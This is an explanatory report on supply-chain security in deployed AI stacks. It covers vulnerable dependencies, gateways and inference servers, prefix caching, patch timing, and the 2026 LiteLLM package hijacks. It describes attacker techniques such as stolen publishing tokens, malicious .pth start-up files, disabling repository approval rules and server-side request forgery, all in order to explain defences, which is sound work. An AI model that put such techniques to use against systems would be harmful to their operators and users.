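# Supply-chain vulnerabilities in AI systems: outdated components, infrastructure dependencies and caching faults

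## What lies underneath a deployed model

A deployed AI model is a trained neural network that an organisation has put behind a network address so that people and programs can send it requests. The model itself is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Answering a request also takes a program that loads the weights into memory, graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, software that accepts and routes requests, and often an outside company that rents out some or all of this. The AI stack is all the software, hardware and outside services needed to answer a request, and most operators wrote only a small part of the software in theirs.

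An AI system's supply chain is the network of people and organisations whose work ends up in the finished system. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) issued with agencies from seven other countries lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of this chain. A supply-chain vulnerability is a weakness that enters a system through one of these parts.

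### Dependencies and known flaws

A dependency is a component that a system needs and someone else maintains. Dependencies usually bring in dependencies of their own, called transitive dependencies, which the operator did not choose. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the source code of 52 open-source language-model projects and found 482 distinct Python packages, 94 of them part of Python itself. Among the projects that published a list of their dependencies, 75.8% named at least one version with a known vulnerability. Listing a vulnerable version does not show that an attacker can reach the flaw, and these repositories hold research and training code more often than production servers, so the figure is best read as a sign of how loosely developers track their dependencies.

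A known flaw normally has a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2026-22778. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, authorised organisations assign each identifier and publish a record with it, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Most records also carry a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10, where 9.0 and above counts as critical. The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The base score describes the flaw but doesn't account for how many people run the affected software or whether anyone is attacking it. Missing information can also raise a score, because the database's practice is to assume the worst and assign a 10 when an announcement gives no details.

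The score a reader sees may come from the software's own maker. NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the database, announced in April that it would no longer routinely add its own score when the organisation that reported the CVE had already supplied one. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency could not keep up.

The most serious common outcome of a flaw is remote code execution, which lets an outsider run their own code on the machine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), a record in an open database of flaws in open-source packages, describes such a flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Its severity score is 8.0, or "high", based on an attacker who is already on a neighbouring network and has some low-level access. The flaw affects only an old engine that vLLM has switched off by default since version 0.8.0, and only when that engine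 splits a model across several machines. The score is therefore relevant only to the few operators who still run vLLM that way.

### The path of one request

Suppose an insurance company runs a chat assistant for its staff, and a claims handler pastes in a customer's letter and asks for a summary.

The browser sends the text to the application, which the insurer's developers built, perhaps on an open-source platform such as Dify or LangFlow. The application adds a system prompt (standing instructions on tone, scope and what to refuse), the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents it has looked up. The request now contains much more confidential material than the handler typed. The application also holds the handler's login session and, in most companies, passwords for internal databases.

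The next component is a gateway, a program or service that passes requests to several model providers and holds the keys for them. A common choice is LiteLLM, open-source software from BerriAI, which according to Real Python's *LiteLLM* entry gives applications a single interface to more than 100 providers. The insurer would run LiteLLM on its own machines; OpenRouter does a similar job as a hosted service. Each team gets a virtual key with a spending limit, while the gateway keeps the real keys that OpenAI or Anthropic uses for billing. LiteLLM's *Getting Started* guide shows how a single line of configuration also sends every prompt and answer to outside logging tools such as Langfuse. Each of these tools is another dependency that holds a copy of the letter. Some gateways also keep a semantic cache, which returns a saved answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one, without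 sending the request on to a provider.

Encryption protects a request on its way to the gateway but usually ends there. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, point out that the gateway's operator can therefore read prompts, credentials and responses. The operator also writes the logs that record which model was used and what it cost, so a customer who suspects that a cheaper model was substituted has to rely on the operator's own account.

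If the gateway forwards the request to a commercial provider, the rest of the processing happens on machines the insurer cannot inspect. If the insurer instead runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, the request goes to the insurer's own inference server, the program that loads the model and uses it to answer requests. vLLM and SGLang, both community open-source projects, are typical in data centres. Ollama, from a company of the same name, is popular on single machines.

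vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes the inside of such a server. An API server process receives the request and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words with a number for each. It hands them to an engine core, which decides when each request runs and looks in the prompt cache for earlier work it can reuse. The computation falls to worker processes, one per GPU, so a machine with four GPUs ordinarily runs six processes. Beneath the workers lie PyTorch, the machine-learning library that the PyTorch Foundation looks after, and CUDA, Nvidia's own software for programming its GPUs. The GPU's memory holds the weights, the letter in numerical form and the same for every other request in progress.

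The answer then returns by the same route. The inference server turns token numbers into text and streams it to the gateway, which records the usage and passes the text to the application for display. Every component that could read the letter can also read and change the summary.

### How a model reads a prompt, and what the KV cache keeps

A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together and produces the first token of the reply. During decode, it appends that token to the text, computes the next one, and repeats until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

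In both phases the central operation is attention. In each layer of the network the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling language-model requests, gives the standard formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables, and d is the length of one key. The product QKᵀ compares each query with each key. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to one, and the model uses these weights to average the values, so each token draws information from the tokens most relevant to it.

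In language models of this kind, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values don't change when more text follows. The server computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. At each decode step, it then computes a query, key and value only for the new token. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole conversation again for every token of the reply.

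The key-value (KV) cache takes up memory in proportion to the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, keys and values together take 131,072 bytes per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens fills about 1.3 gigabytes. Each decode step also reads everything stored so far. For a prompt of S tokens and a reply of T tokens, the total amount read grows as TS + T², according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management. Operators therefore now move cached data between GPUs, ordinary memory and other machines, and each such move opens another channel that needs protection.

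Many requests begin with the same text. Every conversation with the insurer's assistant starts with the same system prompt, and each new turn repeats all the earlier ones. Keys and values depend only on preceding text, so the server can save them from one request and reuse them for any later request that begins with the same text. This is called prompt caching, or prefix caching. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* page, vLLM splits the prompt into fixed-size blocks and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, for each block from its tokens and the previous block's hash. If two blocks have the same hash, their prompts should be identical from the start through the end of that block. In the page's example, which uses blocks of four tokens, a new prompt of 14 tokens shares its first ten with an earlier one. Two full blocks match, so the server reuses the keys and values for eight tokens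 and computes them for the other six.

vLLM's developers call prefix caching "almost a free lunch" because it saves computation without changing the output. Users wait less time for the first token, and operators can serve more customers with the same GPUs. The saving is largest when all customers share one cache, but sharing makes the speed of one customer's answer depend on what other customers typed earlier.

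### Unpatched, tampered with or wired up wrongly

Trouble in a stack like this comes in three kinds, which call for different remedies.

The simplest vulnerability is a known flaw for which a fix exists but the operator has not installed it. Sometimes the maintainers decide not to fix a flaw. In the vLLM case above, they judged the repair too invasive for an engine they had already retired and, according to OSV, advised anyone still using it to keep the machines on a secure network. The remedy is to update the software, or to replace or isolate anything that will not get an update.

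Attackers can also tamper with a component. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a new version of a popular package with malicious code inside, and no CVE exists on the day it appears. Updating quickly increases the risk, since the operators who install new releases fastest are the first to be infected. Verifying where a release came from and waiting a while before installing it both help.

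In the last kind, every component works as its makers intended, but the operator has connected them unsafely. According to vLLM's *Security* page, an API key protects only addresses under certain path prefixes, so an operator who sets one may wrongly assume that it protects the whole server. Without the key, someone can still use the model through an address provided for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, pause the server or replace the model's weights. Likewise, PyTorch's system for communication between machines accepts connections from anywhere and sends messages unencrypted, which its developers regard as intended behaviour for a tool meant for private networks. Updates will not close these openings. The vLLM developers recommend putting a reverse proxy in front of the server to let through only requests to approved addresses, and a firewall around everything else.

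### What an attacker gains

The rewards differ from layer to layer, and some of them require no skill once the attacker can reach the machine.

- Other people's prompts, and the answers to them. A compromised gateway sees all of them. Faults can also spill them without any attacker, as in March 2023, when a bug in a client library for the Redis database showed some ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations.
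- Provider keys, which an attacker can use or resell until the owner notices the bill.
- Free use of the model, at the expense of whoever pays for the GPUs.
- Control over answers. Wang and Tian cite a measurement of 428 commodity routing services that found malicious code injected into tool calls, the instructions by which a model operates other software. An attacker who can replace the weights needs no such interception.
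- The weights themselves, which matter most for a model that a company has trained or adapted privately.
- An outage. Even an ordinary request can cause one if it asks for enough alternative answers at once. vLLM's default limit is 16,384 per request, and its developers suggest 64 or 128 for servers open to the public.
- A foothold in the company's network. Large vLLM installations often use Ray, a system for spreading work over many machines, and anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on all of it. In some of these installations vLLM also copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables, cloud passwords included, to every worker machine unless the operator lists exceptions.

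### What sets an AI stack apart from an ordinary web service

The code underneath a deployed model appears to have the same kinds of weaknesses as other software. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined 295 security advisories that mentioned language-model components and appeared on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. The most common weaknesses were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22), in which a program turns untrusted bytes back into objects and runs whatever they contain. Security engineers have known about all three for decades. Advisory labels come from an existing catalogue of weaknesses, so counting them was unlikely to reveal a new class. But the researchers also read 100 of the advisories individually and found no weakness in the code that was specific to language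 models.

In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at Tencent, who built a scanner for AI software, argue that the gravest risks in such software are rarely classical injection flaws. They rank unauthenticated access to expensive computing and leaked credentials high among the risks. Their account is compatible with the earlier one, despite the apparent disagreement, because the two cover different problems. A server that its owner left open to the internet usually doesn't involve a coding error, and no advisory will record it.

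A model file looks like data but can behave like a program. Some formats run code as the file loads, and model repositories may include scripts that do the same. Web services have nothing quite like this, and staff who would never run an unknown program may download an unknown model without hesitating.

GPUs are expensive, so operators have an incentive to put many customers on each one. Ordinary web services also share machines, but usually with well-tested partitions between them. vLLM provides no isolation between customers who use the same server process. Their requests run together and share the same caches, and its developers advise running a separate instance for each customer who needs isolation. Few operators can do that cheaply with a large model. Gateways also concentrate credentials, since their purpose is to hold the keys to every provider in one place.

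Much of this software is only a few years old and changes quickly, and its version numbers follow no common scheme. Yang and colleagues note that llama.cpp, another popular inference program, labels its releases with build numbers such as b7824, while other projects ship development snapshots or a "latest" tag that points to a new version each week. Conventional scanners identify vulnerable machines by checking whether the software version falls within an affected range. They fail outright or silently return wrong results on labels like these, so an operator may not learn that a patch is due.

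## Outdated components and the race to patch them

A published fix protects a machine only after its operator installs the new version. Several ordinary practices in AI development delay or prevent this.

### How a fixed flaw stays in use

Developers often pin a dependency, which means naming one exact version so that the program behaves the same on every machine. A pinned dependency also misses every later fix. Of the exact pins Liu and colleagues found in open-source language-model projects, 19.8% named a version with a known flaw. StarCoder, a model that writes code, pinned vulnerable versions of both tqdm, which draws progress bars, and transformers, a library for loading and running models.

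The alternative is to accept a range, such as any version from 4.28 onwards. The researchers classed 28.5% of ranges as vulnerable, a higher share than for pinned versions, but they counted every range that included even one vulnerable version. A new installation from an open-ended range normally fetches the newest release, so many of these projects would receive the fix. But a machine set up a year ago still has the release that was newest then.

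Transitive dependencies are harder to update because the operator doesn't control the version list. Mahon and Hou (2025), in *PyPitfall*, analysed 378,573 packages on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and found that 4,655 explicitly require at least one version with a known flaw and 141,044, about 37%, permit one. An operator who forces a newer version on a package that requires an old one may break it, so the package's maintainer has to make the proper repair.

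Some Python packages also bundle compiled libraries, usually written in C or C++. When such a library is fixed, the package's users don't get the fix until the maintainer rebuilds the package with it, and a list of installed Python packages doesn't show the bundled library. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identified 39 vulnerable packages of this kind, with more than 47 million downloads a month between them. The researchers checked the latest release of each package, so updating would not have removed the vulnerabilities.

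Container images also preserve old software. An image is a snapshot of a program together with its libraries and much of an operating system, and operators start new copies from it whenever they need more capacity. Updating a running copy achieves little because new copies still start from the old snapshot. The operator has to rebuild the image and replace every running copy.

Maintainers usually put a fix only in their newest release. Small projects rarely have enough people to backport it, which means applying the same repair to older releases. To get the fix, anyone on an old release must then accept every other change made since, including any that break their code. Going back to an earlier version seldom helps either. Among the packages with known flaws that Liu and colleagues examined, the median number of versions was 155, and the median number of versions with at least one flaw was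 99.

When a Linux distributor backports a fix, the version number may hardly change, so a scanner that compares version numbers can report a flaw that has already been fixed. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* significantly reduces these false alarms by accounting for backported fixes.

### How long flaws last in language-model projects

Liu and colleagues searched a database maintained by the security company Snyk for known flaws in their projects' packages and found 890. Denial of service, which lets an attacker crash or stall a program, was the most common type, with 262 cases. Only 29 flaws let an attacker run arbitrary code, but nine of those were critical.

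The researchers compared these packages with the wider Python ecosystem, using an earlier study by Alfadel and colleagues of 1,396 reports on 698 packages.

| | Packages in language-model projects | Wider Python ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from a flaw's introduction to its disclosure | 56.2 months | 39 months |
| Flaws rated medium | 47.75% | 64.03% |
| Flaws rated high | 30.21% | 25.42% |
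| Median number of versions per package | 155 | 40 |
| Most common type of flaw | Denial of service | Cross-site scripting |

The researchers suggest that packages used for language models receive less scrutiny, which would explain why their flaws go unnoticed for longer. The data aren't enough to settle this, because three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) account for 71% of the 890 flaws. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, accounts for 200 of the 239 flaws made public in 2021. The comparison may therefore reflect TensorFlow's history more than AI software in general.

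Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure and 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days for the late fixes. The remaining 3.1% had no fix. The language-model projects then had to adopt the fixed versions, but only nine of the 52 had accepted any security-related change. Half of the updates that the researchers could trace came within 11 days of the fixed release, and the slowest took 502 days.

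More recent advisories suggest that missing fixes are common in this kind of software. Shifat and colleagues found their 295 GitHub advisories by searching for terms such as "llm" and "openai", then sorted the 133 affected packages by hand. Of these, 84 existed mainly to run or direct language models, and 33 had no real connection with them. Nearly two-thirds of the advisories were rated high or critical in severity. About a fifth had no fix when the researchers collected the data, including 30 of the 162 for Python packages and 10 of the 22 for Go packages. Some fixes may have come later.

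The researchers drew 100 advisories at random from those affecting packages with a real or possible link to language models. Two of the researchers labelled each advisory using a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. They assigned "supply chain" to 44 advisories, "excessive agency" (giving a model more power to act than it needs) to 20 and "prompt injection" (text that manipulates a model) to 18. More than a third of the 100 advisories received several labels.

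"Supply chain" can describe almost any flaw in a component other people build on, so the 44% depends heavily on how the annotators interpreted the label. The overlaps between labels are more informative. Twelve advisories combined supply-chain risk with excessive agency, as when a flawed add-on is part of a system that lets a model run commands. GitHub's advisory format has no field for this connection, and an operator who sorts advisories by severity and package name will miss it.

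### Vulnerable models spread too

A downloaded model is also a dependency, but it lacks most of the tools that tell developers when a package needs replacing. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) starts with 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. The problems ranged from files that can run code when loaded to hidden changes in a model's behaviour. The researchers searched public GitHub code for each model's exact name and also traced software packages, models derived from the flagged ones, and web applications hosted on Hugging Face.

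Developers had named 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22.1%, in 5,040 code repositories. These repositories produced 185 software packages, most of them container images. Other people had built 419 new models from 136 of the flagged ones, and 1,239 web applications referred to at least one flagged model.

These counts include some harmless uses. The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face provides for automated tests, and a name in a file doesn't prove that anyone loads the model. The researchers therefore examined code that loads models through five common frameworks. They found 554 places where the loading method was relevant to the model's type of flaw, and in 553 of them the developer had left the model able to do harm. In 272 cases the loading function had no safeguard. In 261 others it had one, but the developer had omitted it or turned it off. The flags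 are only scanner results, however, and the study did not test whether an attacker could exploit each case.

The sentiment classifier distilbert-student has about 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 repositories. Developers have adapted it into 24 further models, only four of which use a safer file format. Replacing the original file would not repair the adapted models, because each has its own file. For Python packages, tools such as pip-audit and Dependabot compare a project's dependencies with published advisories and warn the developer. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models.

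### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time during which attackers can know of a flaw and a particular machine still has it. It begins with disclosure or first exploitation, whichever comes earlier, and ends when the fix is running on that machine:

exposure window = time of deployed fix − min(time of disclosure, time of first exploitation)

The formula does not include when a fix is released. An early release helps only if the operator installs it, and even a diligent operator cannot close the window until the fix is out.

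A flaw in LMDeploy, a program from Shanghai AI Laboratory for running language models, shows how little time there can be to patch. LMDeploy accepts questions about images and will fetch an image from a web address in the request. According to The Hacker News (2026), the image-fetching function didn't check whether the address belonged to a private network. An outsider could therefore make the server contact internal machines that weren't directly reachable from outside, a weakness known as server-side request forgery. One possible target was the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies a machine with its access credentials. The flaw, CVE-2026-33626, has a CVSS score of 7.5, below the threshold for critical.

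Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on the security company's own honeypot, a decoy server running the vulnerable version. GitHub published the advisory in its main database at 15:04 UTC on April 21, and the first attack reached the decoy at 03:35 the next morning, 12 hours and 31 minutes later. In eight minutes the attacker tried the metadata service, probed for databases and looked for administrative functions. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time, but the advisory named the affected file and the missing check, which was enough information to develop an attack.

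An operator who installs updates every 30 days waits an average of 15 days after an advisory appears, since it can appear at any point in the cycle. That is 360 hours, about 29 times as long as the attacker took. The table repeats the calculation for shorter cycles, assuming that a fix is ready when the advisory appears and takes no time to install.

| Updates installed | Average wait | Compared with 12 h 31 min | Chance of updating before the first attack |
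|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 29 times as long | 2% |
| Every 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 times as long | 7% |
| Every day | 12 hours | about equal | 52% |

Even daily updates would have come too late almost half the time. However, LMDeploy's maintainers had posted an advisory on their own project page on April 18, so the window opened that day under the definition above. Sysdig left this advisory out of its calculation because GitHub offers no simple way to search such pages. Operators who followed the project directly had about three and a half days to act before the attack, while those who relied on GitHub's main database had half a day. A single decoy also can't show how many real servers were attacked that night, or whether any were attacked earlier.

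With so little time, operators need defences that work before the update arrives. Sysdig recommends configuring Amazon's metadata service to require a session token, which an attacker can't obtain this way, and allowing inference servers to contact only the outside addresses they need. Both measures also limit the damage from future flaws of the same kind. Operators who can't upgrade to version 0.12.3, which contains the fix, can strip image addresses from requests or switch off image models.

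According to Sysdig, companies often deploy systems such as inference servers outside their normal security review. They can't patch servers they don't know about, which is one reason to keep component lists. Waiting to install new releases in order to avoid tampered ones also leaves systems vulnerable for longer, so operators need a faster route for urgent security fixes.

### More flaws and faster attacks

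AI has made flaws much easier to find. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) tracks records from the CVE Program, and its monthly figures add up to 47,801 records for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to December 5. The count for November 2026 was 17,223, up from 3,009 a year earlier. Growth was steepest after April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find vulnerabilities on its own.

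The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to organisations clearing old backlogs, more advisories on GitHub and the growing amount of software. But Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, attributes most of the growth to AI. VulnCheck credited Anthropic, the leading laboratory in the field, with only 442 CVEs by November 9, about 0.5% of the year's total, but many other researchers and companies now search code with AI tools.

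Finding a flaw before attackers do improves security only if the fix reaches users. A fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's threat analysts attribute this year's rise in exploitation mainly to attacks on flaws with published fixes, and suspect that attackers use AI to study patches and advisories. The analysts describe a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent discovered. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more had joined by the seventh.

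The evidence on the total number of exploited flaws is mixed. Google counted 141 between January and August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. In July, however, Carrier Management (2026) reported no increase in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, using a wider definition, puts the exploited share of CVEs at a steady rate of about 1.4%. A steady share of a total that has doubled would mean twice as many exploited flaws. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, the number of exploited flaws should not be divided by the number of CVEs, because the latter grew partly as a result of more organisations gaining the right to issue them.

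These catalogues can also miss attacks on AI software. LMDeploy's flaw was not in the government catalogue when Sysdig published its report, so an operator who patched only the flaws listed there would not have fixed it.

More CVEs do not necessarily mean proportionally more updates to install, because one new version can repair many flaws. A single TensorFlow release, for example, fixed 117 minor ones. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* describes a June forecast of roughly double the work for teams that maintain code but a steady load for teams that patch live systems. The year's CVE total has since passed the forecast by more than 43,000, so the prediction of a steady load deserves some caution.

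### Can an attacker reach the flaw?

A common objection to these counts is that most flaws in a program's dependencies can't affect it. Suppose the insurer's chat assistant reads PDF files with a library that has a flaw in its code for filling in forms. If the assistant only extracts text, the flawed code never runs.

Reachability analysis tries to identify such cases. A tool first builds a call graph, a map of which functions in a program call which others. It then follows every chain of calls from the program's entry points, such as the function that receives a user's request. If no path leads to the vulnerable function, the tool marks the flaw as unreachable.

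The result depends on what the map includes. *CAPE* (2026), which describes a system for ranking vulnerabilities, leaves out test files because they import almost everything in a package and make unused code look active. It also ignores links that only record which package a function belongs to, because following them would make the whole package seem reachable whenever any one of its functions was used.

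*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tested reachability analysis on 12 popular Go projects. It cut the number of flaws reported by scanners from 121 to 31, a reduction of 74.4%. Go suits the method unusually well because its vulnerability database lists the affected functions. Most advisories elsewhere don't provide this information in machine-readable form, so someone has to identify the functions by hand before the analysis can start. Most AI software is written in Python, where this manual step is usually needed.

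Python also makes it easier to miss a real path. A Python program can choose which function to call while it is running, perhaps from a line in a configuration file, and a tool that only reads the source code may miss the connection. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar problem with model names, which often passed through variables and helper functions before reaching the code that loads a model. Compiled libraries create another gap because a map of the Python code ends where the program calls into C. The tool in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* closes this gap by mapping the Python and compiled code separately and joining the two maps, but any omissions in either map carry over to the joined one.

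A "reachable" result can also be misleading. The path may exist only with a setting that the operator has switched off, as with the retired vLLM engine, or an attacker may have no way to supply the input that triggers the flaw. These errors lead to unnecessary updates, whereas a false "unreachable" result can let an attacker take over the whole server. It is therefore safer to use the analysis to decide what to patch first than to justify not patching.

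The objection is therefore right about many entries on a scanner's list, but it applies less to the most exposed parts of an AI stack. LMDeploy's flaw was in code that handles ordinary requests containing an image, and CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM was in code that handles requests containing a video. Operators can find flaws like these without a call graph by checking which components process input from outsiders. These flaws need a fix or a workaround within hours. Reachability analysis can help rank the rest if the operator repeats it whenever the application changes, because a new feature may call a flawed function that the application didn't use before.

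## Hijacked packages and release pipelines

Installing updates quickly protects a server only if the new release contains what its maintainers wrote. Twice in 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, the gateway software described earlier. Operators who installed new releases fastest were the most likely to get the malicious versions.

### From source code to server

A Python package starts as source code in a repository, usually on GitHub. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and after a colleague approves it, the change joins the main branch. To publish a new version, the maintainers start the release pipeline, an automated system that fetches the source, runs tests and security scans, and calls a build tool to pack the code into a wheel, an archive ready to install. The pipeline then signs the wheel and uploads it to PyPI, using a token that works like a password.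 Many projects also publish container images to separate registries.

A user's installer, such as pip, chooses a version, downloads the wheel and its dependencies, and unpacks them into the site-packages folder. Installers don't compare the wheel with the source on GitHub, so a wheel can contain code that never appeared there.

An attacker can interfere at several points along this route. Someone who takes over a maintainer's account can change the source or the pipeline. A tampered build tool or scanner can add code to the package or read the pipeline's passwords. An attacker with a stolen publishing token can upload a wheel built elsewhere. An attacker can also register a new package under a lookalike name, without breaking into anything, and wait for people to install it by mistake.

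Most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and the registry receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. Hijacking an established package is harder but reaches far more machines, because thousands of automated systems already install it without anyone checking it.

In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a package to PyPI under the name torchtriton, the same name as a component that PyTorch's nightly test builds normally fetched from PyTorch's own server. Pip installed the PyPI copy instead, so people who installed those builds on Linux between December 25 and 30 received a program that sent files and keys from their machines to the attacker.

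### March 2026: a scanner with access to the passwords

The first LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy on March 19, 2026. The group also redirected 75 of the 76 tags of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. A tag is a readable name for one state of the source code, and anyone who controls the repository can move it, so even projects that requested a particular tag could receive the attackers' code.

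LiteLLM used Trivy in its pipeline to check its own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses that let attackers break in through a poisoned copy of the scanner. The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a known version, all steps shared one environment, and that environment held the credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries as fixed values. The poisoned copy could therefore read all of these credentials, although the scanner didn't need them to do its job.

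On March 24 at 10:39 UTC the attackers used the stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They uploaded both directly to PyPI, so the source on GitHub stayed clean. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. Users of the official container image were not affected because its build pinned exact versions of its components. Frameworks for building AI agents installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, so the attack also reached some people who had never chosen to use it.

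LiteLLM's maintainers said the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports that 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between their upload and their quarantine, which blocks installation. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine. Its download count also fits poorly with the shorter time. Users install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would produce about 68,000 installations across all versions. The malicious versions alone were downloaded more than 119,000 times. Installations on a busy morning could exceed the weekly average, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

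At the same rate, there would be about 258,000 installations in 152 minutes. Comparing this with the 119,000 downloads, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version instead of a pinned one. Many of the downloads came from automated systems that may install a package repeatedly, so 119,000 is not a count of victims.

A bug in the malware helped expose the attack, which might otherwise have gone undetected for longer. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon saw his computer run out of memory shortly after Python started. Version 1.82.8 launched a new Python process whenever Python started, so each new process launched another. McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, and word spread within the hour. PyPI received 13 reports, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after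 the upload.

### Why code that runs at start-up is worse

The two March versions differed in when their malicious code ran. As HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains, the code in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module, which acts as a gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes whenever it starts.

Python checks the site-packages folder for files ending in ".pth" before it runs any program. These files normally list extra folders to search for code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with the word "import". Python will load a module called sitecustomize too, if it finds one. Both features let administrators adjust an installation without editing every program, but any package that can place a file in the folder can also use them.

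Suppose the insurer from the earlier example installs LiteLLM on a server that also runs a nightly backup script in Python. The script never imports LiteLLM, but it uses the same site-packages folder, so the malicious code runs each time the backup starts. The code has the script's permissions and can read its passwords, which may give access to databases that the gateway can't reach. Even uninstalling the package with pip runs the code once more, because pip starts Python.

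Programs with a separate Python environment have their own site-packages folder, so they don't load the file. Malware running under the same user account can still read their files. Reachability analysis doesn't help, because start-up code runs without any call from the operator's program.

In May 2026, TeamPCP published a malicious version of mistralai, the package that connects Python programs to Mistral AI's models. Mistral AI had never released a version with that number, 2.4.6. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the attack, the malicious code ran only on Linux and only when a program imported the package. It downloaded a second program, named to resemble Hugging Face's transformers library, that stole credentials. On systems in certain regions, the second program also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file. PyPI quarantined the whole mistralai project.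 The same campaign also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages.

LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service with ordinary web requests and doesn't use the mistralai package. Developers can often avoid a provider's package this way, but they then have to write and maintain the requests themselves.

Attackers use credentials stolen from one project's developers to compromise the next project. Datadog Security Labs traced the March campaign through Trivy, JavaScript packages and the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM, and then to telnyx, a telephone-service package, on March 27. A gateway such as LiteLLM is an attractive target because of the keys stored beside it.

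### October 2026: the maintainers' own pipeline

The second compromise began on May 27, 2026, when someone added a configuration file to one of LiteLLM's public repositories. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system through which AI agents wrote code and opened pull requests. LiteLLM's staff noticed the mistake almost at once. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the team overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Overwriting a file hides it from a repository's ordinary history but doesn't affect copies that other people have already made. The master key still worked 136 days later.

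On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter the platform, an experimental tool, and found a GitHub token there. The platform needed the token only to open pull requests, but the token belonged to the account that owned LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had all of that account's permissions, which gave the attacker control of every repository the company had. GitHub normally asks for a second proof of identity at login and again before sensitive changes, but a token of this type skips both checks because it counts as already logged in.

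The attacker then added temporary branches to internal repositories and ran pipeline jobs that sent out whatever secrets they could read, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of two such runs within minutes. The attacker then obtained tokens for other internal systems and searched those systems mainly for keys to model providers.

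To publish a malicious release, the attacker tried to change the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases so that the pipeline would fetch its source from elsewhere. The repository's strict approval rules blocked the proposal. On October 21 the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the rules and made the change. The pipeline then fetched its source from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

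The one remaining safeguard was that a release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the maintainers had relaxed this rule to publish bug fixes more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, and they believe the attacker used separate accounts to attract less attention.

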